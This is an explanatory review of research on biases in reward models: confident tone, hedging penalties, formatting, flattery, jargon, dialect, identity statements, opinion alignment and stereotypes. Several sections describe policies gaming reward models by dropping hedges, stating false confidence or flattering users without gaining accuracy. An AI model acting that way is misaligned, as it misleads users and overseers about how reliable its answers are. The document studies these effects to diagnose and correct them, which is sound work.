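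## Confident tone, formatting and flattery

Raters notice how an answer sounds as soon as they read it, but checking whether it is true takes longer. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone and formatting among the features that reliably won raters' approval and that training can therefore exploit. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others, and in several cases raters don't share the reward model's preference.

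### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in chatbot responses and another group score the same responses for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors in the responses. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

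| Instruction to the model | Factual error rate according to crowdworkers | Factual error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so the rise in their own rate could be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups' rates for assertive responses is too large for that. The researchers had designed the experiment, so they weren't independent judges. They also left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common.

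Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, because good answers may come across as more assertive. But Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked a response as factually wrong more often when it was shown with a prompt it wasn't written for, even though a mismatched prompt can't make a true statement false. This suggests that raters' general impression of a response affects how they mark errors. An assertive tone could make a good first impression and so lead them to mark fewer factual errors.

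### A hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran a trivia game in which participants could rely on an AI helper or look the answer up. The helper's answers included a hedged but correct one, "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila," and a confident but wrong one, "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville."

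Suppose a rater has to choose between these two answers but doesn't know the capital and has no time to check. Both answers are fluent and name a real town in Vanuatu, so the only difference the rater can use is that one sounds sure.

Fein and colleagues describe how a reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank four kinds of response, from best to worst: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. A rater who can't tell correct responses from wrong ones can only distinguish direct from hedged. If that rater prefers direct responses, the direct wrong one moves from last place to a tie for first.

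Ranking by tone can still be reasonable. *Wrong with Confidence* measured how often language models hedge without being asked to. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Suppose that a pair has one answer of each kind, that exactly one is correct, and that the two error rates are independent. The probability that the unhedged answer is the correct one is

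$$\frac{0.598 \times 0.640}{0.598 \times 0.640 + 0.360 \times 0.402} \approx 0.73$$

A rater who always picks the unhedged answer would therefore label 73% of these pairs correctly, which is much better than guessing. But the other 27% of labels would all favour a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to penalise hedging itself.

### Do raters penalise uncertainty too much?

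Zhou and colleagues looked for such a penalty in four datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They searched for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm sure", or doubt, such as "I think". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts that expressed doubt won 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty, and 9% less often than texts that expressed neither.

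Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters tended to prefer plain texts to texts that contained them. So these raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly liking expressions of certainty.

Zhou and colleagues call this a bias against uncertainty, but their own data suggest that hedged answers deserved some penalty. When they asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, answers expressing certainty were correct 53% of the time and answers expressing doubt 32%. If a rater checked one answer of each kind, chose the correct one, and flipped a coin when both were right or both were wrong, they would choose the confident answer about 60% of the time. The preference for confident answers in the datasets was no stronger than that. The raters may have been penalising errors rather than hedges, though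 the models' answers and the texts in the datasets are too different to be sure.

The OpenAssistant reward model favored plain wording much more clearly. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged wording predicts that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, interprets these scores as a sign of bias in the human preference data. But the raters' preference in that data was slight, so the reward model may have exaggerated it. It's hard to be sure, because a hedge makes up much more of a one-line answer than of a long one.

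### Stated confidence and newer tests

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of the same response, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The two models they focused on, a reward model and a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs, consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

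Raters probably didn't teach this preference directly, because preference datasets rarely contain responses with confidence scores. The models may have generalised from confident wording, or the preference may have come from the base model.

Newer reward models also penalise hedging. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty to the start of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong answers. The researchers reduced the bias in every model by removing a direction from its internal representation, the method they also used for length. After the correction, models favoured direct answers if they had ranked the pair correctly without hedges, and hedged answers if they had ranked it incorrectly.

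Leng and colleagues tried two other corrections. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The second removes the confidence number before scoring the response, then adjusts the score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the response's score without the stated confidence, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below average, the same confidence subtracts 0.8 points. The policy gains from high confidence only when the reward model scores the response above average, so its confidence follows the reward model's score, which may be wrong.

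On a test of common-sense questions, the stated confidence of a Llama model trained with ordinary reward training differed from its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The first method reduced the gap to 12 points and the second to 5, with similar accuracy.

Ordinary reward training doesn't always make overconfidence worse. In nine of twelve comparisons of the Llama model before and after this training, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, probably in part because accuracy rose. More recently, Lamparth and colleagues trained another Llama model with a Skywork reward model and found that the Llama model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level.

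### When confidence is a fair signal

Confidence helps a rater when it rises and falls with accuracy. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' game, the AI helper's confident answers were always right and its hedged ones always wrong. Participants got feedback after each question and made the right choice 97% of the time.

In another version, the helper gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants then made the right choice only 86% of the time in rounds where the helper's tone matched its accuracy. The errors also led them to rely more on hedged answers, which were still always wrong.

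Hedging in real chatbots' answers is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Given a random wrong answer and a random correct one, hedging identifies the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Some questions left out necessary information, so the models had to guess what the user meant, but wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions.

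An answer without a hedge can also mislead people. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, people who saw only the opening words of an answer relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements like "I'm certain". They took plain statements as a sign of confidence, even though a chatbot may produce them by default.

Hedging conventions also vary between languages, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points out. A rater could therefore mistake polite hedging for real doubt.

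Training can further weaken the link between expressed confidence and accuracy. If a reward model penalises hedges regardless of accuracy, a policy can learn to raise its score by deleting phrases such as "I'm not certain" without becoming more accurate. Raters who later read its output then have less information about how reliable it is.

### Paired edits for five features

Comparisons of ordinary responses don't easily separate a preference for tone from a preference for content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead edited responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user.

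For each prompt, they had GPT‑4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, so any quirks GPT‑4o introduces when it rewrites text should appear in both versions. However, an instruction to add technical terms could also change what the response says.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions were about language-processing research. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data.

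The reward models and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was lowest for lists and highest for jargon and vagueness, where it exceeded 50%. In one example, a vague response to a question about research on clarification questions listed many broad topics without explaining any. People preferred a version with specific technical detail, but the reward models scored the vague one higher.

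### Lists and flattery

Reward models seem to prefer lists, as people do. They scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people preferred it, and their rankings differed from people's in only 12.6% of pairs. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. Preferring lists might not be a bias, since a list can be easier to read, but it would be one if raters had to judge accuracy alone or if the list broke up an argument that needed continuous prose. We can't tell from the test whether raters also like bold type.

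In the flattery test, the prompts expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the edited responses validated the user's view. People preferred the more agreeable version only about half the time, and the reward models favoured it slightly less often. Language models acting as judges favoured it about 75–85% of the time.

Raters who split evenly across all pairs could still reward flattery on some prompts by preferring agreement, as the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested did. The reward models in this test also disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, even though the models and humans had similar averages.

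The test may also underestimate how much flattery appeals to real users. The crowdworkers read replies to somebody else's opinion, while users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to themselves, and flattery probably works best on the person it is aimed at. GPT‑4o was also instructed not to be over the top in its edits.

### Tastes that raters don't share

Crowdworkers preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models favoured it in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The tests of padded mathematics solutions didn't include human choices for comparison. Here, the reward models favoured padding on average, although people mostly didn't.

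The training data suggest an explanation for the bias toward jargon. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Technical terms often come with expert content, so raters could have picked the more expert answer while disliking its vocabulary. A reward model trained on those choices might not learn to separate jargon from expertise. Edited pairs can separate them because both versions are supposed to have the same content.

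Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. Across the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the crowdworkers'. This is good evidence that the models depart from the crowdworkers' tastes, but weaker evidence that they exaggerate their training labels. For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is below the 54.4% in the training data, so their mistake may have been failing to learn a dislike that the labels didn't show. The crowdworkers also didn't produce the training labels, and whoever did may have had different tastes.

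### Retraining on edited pairs

To correct the reward models, the researchers started with training pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT‑4o add it to the rejected response, then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen response. This took 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

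| Feature | Change in how often the edited version scored higher | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

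Retraining clearly brought the reward models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. The models also favoured the longer version less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs did not clearly improve. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

The researchers also trained the models to reduce their biases towards length, jargon and vagueness together. The models then favoured the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, still more often than people did, and the version with more jargon in about 23%, close to the human rate. This training lowered their RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

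The results for lists and agreement show a weakness of the method. Every new pair adds the feature to the response that raters had already rejected, so the reward model learns only to penalise it. That makes sense for padding, but people liked lists, and the original reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the rise in disagreement for both features as overcorrection, although the intervals are wide enough that there may have been no real change.

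## Tests of reward models for bias by dialect, race, gender and opinion

Paired edits can also test whether a reward model's scores depend on a person's social group. Each edit changes only one sign of the group, such as the person's dialect or the word "woman". A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any change in score comes from the edit.

The effect of a score gap on training depends on whether the tester edited the response or the prompt. Training can act on any gap between two versions of a response because both answer the same prompt. Responses to different prompts aren't compared with each other, so adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change what a policy learns.

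### African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 public reward models on RewardBench and on a version rewritten in African American Language, also called African American English. The researchers removed programming examples, then used software with ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules to convert the prompts and responses. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

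All 17 models picked the better response less often in the dialect version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. For a model with 80% accuracy, this means a fifth more errors. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but the answer "1234" higher in the dialect version.

Lower accuracy doesn't show that the dialect itself lowers scores, because a reward model could be worse at telling good responses from bad ones in unfamiliar English. The researchers therefore also compared the scores of the two versions of each response. Every model scored the mainstream versions higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. If those are standard deviations of the score differences, and the differences follow a bell curve, the mainstream version would score higher about 67% to 85% of the time.

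The models also favoured responses in mainstream English when the prompt was in the dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore push it to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English.

The results were different for texts that people had written. The researchers compared social media posts and transcribed speech in the dialect with mainstream versions by human translators. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no clear difference.

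One explanation is that the software produces unnatural text. Dialect speakers who checked the spelling rules on social media posts reported that the altered posts kept their meaning well but were only moderately natural. The reward models may therefore have penalised odd spelling rather than the dialect. But the human-written texts were also a poor test, because they had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot responses. A useful control would be to make the same number of grammar and spelling changes without following any dialect. If scores fell just as far, the penalty would be for non-standard English in general, though it would still affect dialect speakers.

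### Identity statements in responses

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), Kumar, He and colleagues put statements such as "I am a woman" at the start of responses. They trained reward models from seven older base models, including Llama 2. Some of the training data came from Reddit, where upvotes replaced raters' choices, and some from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Unlike most reward models, theirs processed both responses together before producing a score.

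The first test compared copies of the same response with different opening statements. A Llama 2 model trained on legal advice from Reddit favoured "I am a woman" over "I am a man" in 90% of pairs, and over no opening statement in 99%. It favoured "I am black" over "I am white" in 79%.

Like the correlations between length and score, these percentages measure how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. If "I am a woman" added only 0.01 to every response's score, the text containing it would score higher in every comparison between otherwise identical texts, but the phrase would almost never change which of two different answers scored higher.

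Raw score gaps can't be compared between models either, because reward models use different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) instead compares how often each model favours a given version, though this again leaves out the size of the preference.

In their other test, Kumar and colleagues added the statements to pairs of different answers and measured how often the model still preferred the one with more upvotes. This test better shows how much the statements matter, because the answers also have real differences that affect the model's preference. The accuracies below are for the same Llama 2 model, calculated from the changes they report.

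| Statement on the better answer | Statement on the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | 85% |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | 70% |
| None | "I am a woman" | 61% |
| "I am black" | "I am white" | 86% |
| "I am white" | "I am black" | 69% |

Swapping the gender statements changed accuracy by 15 points, so in many pairs they outweighed the difference between the two answers. On data from a Reddit forum about human resources, putting the male statement on the better answer and the female one on the worse answer reduced accuracy to 47%, below chance.

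The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit data favoured the female statement over the male one and tended to favour "I am black" over "I am white". Models trained on HH-RLHF generally favoured responses without any such statement and tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black", though the results for race were noisier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that human self-descriptions looked out of place in HH-RLHF because machines wrote its responses.

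Comparing an answer that opens with "I am a woman" to the same answer without that statement mixes the effect of the group on the score with the effect of an odd opening sentence. Comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man" mostly avoids this, since both are equally odd. Even this comparison can mix in other effects, because in an answer about pregnancy discrimination, for example, "I am a woman" could suggest personal experience.

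To reduce the bias, the researchers added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen identity statements and kept the original label. This teaches the model that the statements don't predict which answer people prefer. In a Llama 2 model, the method greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy, with little loss on ordinary pairs. Training with race statements also reduced the effect of gender statements, but less. The method assumes that an identity statement should never change a rater's choice.

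### Race and gender in the prompt

Chatbot users are more likely to mention their own race or gender than to see a chatbot claim one. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested the first case with 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. The researchers thought this difference shouldn't affect the answer to any of the prompts, such as a request for cooking instructions.

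A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and only those without race or gender words were kept. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model then scored each of these under both versions of the prompt.

| | Race: white minus Black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
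| Average difference for responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average difference for responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Identical responses scored higher when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant advantage of 0.24 cancels out in ordinary reward training. It could matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only conversations above a fixed score as training data, because more conversations that mention white or male people would then be kept.

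The last two rows matter more for training. Switching from the Black to the white prompt raises the reward by 0.331 for responses written for the white prompt but only by 0.153 for those written for the Black prompt, so the gap between the two kinds of response shifts by 0.178. For gender, it shifts by 0.291. The reward model favours responses written for the group in the prompt, even though the group was supposed to be irrelevant.

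Under the formula for the best possible policy with a KL weight of 0.1, a shift of 0.178 would make the odds of the first kind of response over the second about six times higher under the white prompt, other things equal. The same calculation for gender gives a factor of 18. Both figures are only illustrations, because they use average differences and assume perfect optimisation.

Some of this shift may not be bias. The software that checked for race and gender words didn't recognise names or indirect clues, so it could have counted a response that used a woman's name as neutral. Such a response would fit the female prompt better, so it would be reasonable for it to score higher there.

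### What training did to the answers

Demir and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with this reward model. They started from a version tuned on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. This version treated groups similarly but wasn't very helpful. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others, so it never compares the answers given to a man with those given to a woman.

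Ordinary training raised the model's helpfulness score from the reward model, but it also made the model treat groups less equally. In scenarios such as whether to approve a loan, its yes-or-no decisions depended more on race and gender. Three AI judges also rated its written answers lower for equal treatment of groups in content, tone and assumed ability.

The reward model's sensitivity to group could have caused this, but the experiment doesn't include training with a reward model that lacks that sensitivity. Some of the change may have come from the language model learning to write more detailed answers, which give it more opportunities to treat people differently.

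The researchers tried four corrections:

- Making the policy's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts worked well on multiple-choice tests but less well on written answers. After this training, the model told a white person who asked about saving money that race was irrelevant, but referred a Black person to Black-led banks and churches.
- Scoring each response under both prompts and averaging the scores reduced stereotypes, but it doesn't penalise a difference between the two scores. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.
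- Pushing the average scores of the two sets of responses together ignores the fact that scores under different prompts may have different zero points.
- The most successful method avoids that problem by comparing both sets under the same prompt. It takes the responses written for a man, swaps the gender words, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the responses written for her. If the averages differ, the method adjusts the rewards to bring them closer.

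The AI judges rated the last method highest, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But none of the corrections fully preserved the starting model's equal treatment, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions still grew. The judges' ratings are also uncertain, because each judge saw only one response and had to estimate how the model would have answered a person from the other group. Agreement between judges on these prompts was only about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

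### When an answer should depend on the person

A policy that gave everyone the same answer would pass any paired-edit test on prompts, but it would be wrong for a patient whose sex changes the likely diagnosis. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted their prompt pairs by whether the answer should stay the same (1,737 pairs), should change (379), or could do either (466). For example, requests for notable female and male filmmakers need different answers, while advice before a blind date could reasonably be the same or different.

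A language model applied these labels using rules the researchers developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that the rules contain contestable value judgements. For instance, someone might argue that information about Black-led banks is useful to a Black saver. Most people would probably still object if the chatbot gave that saver less general advice or assumed that they knew less about money.

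The researchers also trained a model on a mixture that included prompts where the answer should change, and applied the correction only to prompts where the answer should stay the same. The model's written answers still used race and gender where relevant. But on multiple-choice questions where the right answer required treating groups differently, it answered fewer correctly than a model trained without the correction.

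A preference for replies in mainstream English might match what some users want, even though replying to people in their own dialect might seem fairer. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. The fall in accuracy is harder to defend, because users who write in dialect still want the better response.

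### Agreement with different groups

Li and colleagues used the real conversations in PRISM to check how often nine public reward models ranked responses in the same order as the participants had. For each attribute, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. Depending on the model, the gap was 1 to 6 percentage points by gender, 4 to 8 by ethnicity and 8 to 16 by religion.

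These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the difference between the highest and lowest group tends to grow with the number of groups. Suppose a reward model agrees equally well with every group, and each group's measured agreement has a standard error of 2 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 3.4 points among three groups and 6.2 points among ten. Small groups, such as followers of folk religions, can make the gap larger.

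The differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, and those by religion for eight, so chance probably doesn't explain everything. But the tests seem to treat several comparisons by the same person as independent, which would overstate the significance. PRISM participants also chose their own topics, so a reward model could agree less with one group because its members asked harder questions.

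Li and colleagues also had GPT‑4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian answers −6.94 and Muslim answers −7.08. Answers from White perspectives averaged −5.47 and those from Black perspectives −5.79. GPT‑4o wrote a new answer for each group instead of editing a shared one, so the answers could have differed in length, clarity or tone as well as opinion. The scores also depend on GPT‑4o's portrayal of each group, which may be a stereotype.

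Their correction, called FaRM, fine-tunes a reward model on pairs of these answers. If two groups' answers to the same question have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, it minimises

$$(1-\lambda)(r_1-r_2)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

averaged over the pairs. The first term pulls the scores together, while the second penalises moving the network's weights $\theta$ away from their original values $\theta_0$. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance. With $\lambda$ at 0, a reward model could reach a perfect result by giving every response the same score.

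In a small Llama reward model, FaRM reduced the average gap in agreement across the nine attributes from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench fell by 5 to 11 points, more than the average fall from converting prompts into dialect. In a smaller Gemma model, the gap shrank by a similar amount and accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for some poorly served groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones, so at least part of the narrowing was a real gain. They seem to have chosen $\lambda$ using the test data, which probably makes the results look better than they would be on new data.

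Equal scores for two groups' answers make sense when both are reasonable opinions on a matter of values, but not when one contains a factual error.

### Opinions on survey questions

Elle tested seven reward models on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. A reward model doesn't choose an answer, so she scored every option and converted the scores into percentages:

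$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

She then compared these percentages with each group's answers. For ordered options, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", her measure depends on how many percentage points would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two sets match. The measure runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies relatively badly. The ranking of groups was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for rankings by income but only 0.30 for rankings by ethnicity.

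This doesn't necessarily mean that the models rewarded the opinions of less educated Southerners. If a reward model has little preference among the options, the formula gives each option a similar percentage. Those percentages will match the answers of a divided group better than those of a united one, whatever opinions the groups hold.

Suppose a reward model gives 25% to each of a question's four ordered options. One group answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another answers 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. Both groups lean the same way, but the model's match is 0.83 with the first and 0.64 with the second. Groups would therefore rank in a similar order by their match with several models that have weak preferences, even if those models shared no opinions. The poor match with people at the political extremes fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A simple check would be to include an artificial model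 that gives every option the same score, and see how the groups rank by their match with it.

Elle also tried to change the results by describing a group in the prompt, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the answer filled in. The effects were tiny (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard measure), and most models matched the group better without the description. Demir and colleagues showed that mentioning a group can change scores, but Elle's results suggest that doing so doesn't reliably bring the scores closer to the group's opinions.

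Elle collected most of her data in the third quarter of 2024 and used only one format for the survey questions. Newer reward models, or a different format, might give other results.

### Stereotypes

Researchers can also test reward models on texts they labelled as stereotypes. On BBQ, the question set that includes the bombing example, the seven models Elle tested made different mistakes. One never chose "unknown", even when the text didn't contain the answer, while another chose it most of the time. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

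Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models in a paper that first appeared in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*. They focused on five strong models and used 2,123 sentence pairs from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes and opposing statements. One item says a man is an Arab from the Middle East, then continues with either "He is a pacifist" or a sentence calling him a probable terrorist.

The leading models tended to favour sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and professions. An overall score can hide this difference. If a model chose the anti-stereotype in 60% of the 976 race pairs and 40% of the 827 profession pairs, the combined rate would be 51%, which looks almost neutral.

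The difference may arise because reward models penalise hostile language. Calling someone a terrorist is both stereotyped and hostile, while saying that a nurse is caring is only stereotyped. The sentences in a pair differ in more than the stereotype, so the test can't separate the effect of hostility from the effect of the stereotype.

The researchers also used more closely matched pairs, changing only the pronoun in sentences about people in different occupations. The direction of the gender bias varied between models, and the model with the least bias on one of the two datasets preferred gender stereotypes most strongly on the other. A single test therefore isn't enough to show that a reward model is unbiased.

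The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In a test of everyday moral judgement, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs when the prompt was a general question, but in 99.6% when the prompt gave more specific instructions. The low result came from the test's format rather than poor moral judgement. The stereotype tests might be sensitive to wording in the same way.

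Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that, across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with stronger avoidance of stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was negative (−0.37), but with only 24 models, this could easily be due to chance. Still, the result gives developers no reason to expect that choosing a reward model with a higher benchmark score will reduce gender bias.

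## How much of the bias comes from the raters

The tests for dialect, gender and opinion measured biases in reward models' scores, but mostly couldn't show where those biases came from. Calling a bias "inherited" suggests that the raters passed it on. But the base model, the choice of responses to compare, and chance during training also shape a reward model, and sometimes another AI wrote the labels instead of human raters.

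Kumar and colleagues found that the racial bias in their reward models changed direction depending on whether the models were trained on Reddit data or HH-RLHF. Both sets of reward models used the same base models, so the training data clearly mattered. But the two datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the reversal doesn't show that the people who chose between the responses were responsible.

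### Changing one thing at a time

To blame a particular source, an experiment has to change that source and keep the rest the same.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | The people who choose | Prompts, responses, instructions and base model |
| Base model | The pretrained model | Every labelled pair and the training settings |
| Responses | The chatbots that write them | Raters, prompts, instructions and base model |
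| AI labels | Human choices, replaced by a model's | Prompts, responses, instructions and base model |
| Chance | The random seed | Everything else |

Suppose two groups of raters label the same pairs, and a developer trains four reward models, one for each combination of rater group and base model. With the first base model, the warm reply to the panicking presenter scores 0.9 above the blunt one for group A and 0.4 above it for group B. With the second, the gaps are 1.2 and 0.7. Changing the raters therefore moves the gap by 0.5, and changing the base model moves it by 0.3. A bias that both groups share wouldn't show up as a difference between them, so neither figure is a share of the total bias. To find a shared bias, the developer would need an outside standard, such as an answer key.

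A difference between two reward models that were each trained once may be partly due to chance, and the effect of chance can be large. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same preference data, all attached to one frozen Gemma model. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of more than 2 points. A 2-point gap between two responses means an 88% predicted preference for the higher-scoring one. Some of the variation could come from layers scoring every response higher or lower by a constant amount, which wouldn't affect any comparison between responses.

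### What the base model contributes

The best evidence that some of the bias has a source other than the raters comes from Christian and colleagues. They had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used a dictionary that psychologists had validated to identify words about agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and words about communion, or relationships with people ("love", "friends").

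The researchers tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered moderate. When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, using 27 other prompts, the pattern reversed. This is a useful check, because a reward model that scored the word "freedom" highly regardless of the question would have done so in both cases.

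These preferences are relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words at the top of both model families' lists. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The ten models also differed in their training data and methods, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the base model. But Llama and Gemma showed the same split before any reward training. It appeared in the probabilities that both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions gave to the words.

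They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. Solving the formula for the best policy for $r$ gives the reward that would turn one language model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

This formula gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. With this weighting, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

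Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical preference pairs and settings, so any difference between the two must come from the base model or from chance. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The labels led the Gemma model to score agency words higher and the Llama model to score communion words higher, but they didn't eliminate the gap.

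Training on more data reduced the difference between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The researchers used subsets of another collection, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and found that roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference. PRISM yields only about 58,000. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, still differed from the Llama one after training on 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a striking gap, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

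Probably very few preference pairs set freedom against love, so it makes sense that the base model had a lasting influence there.

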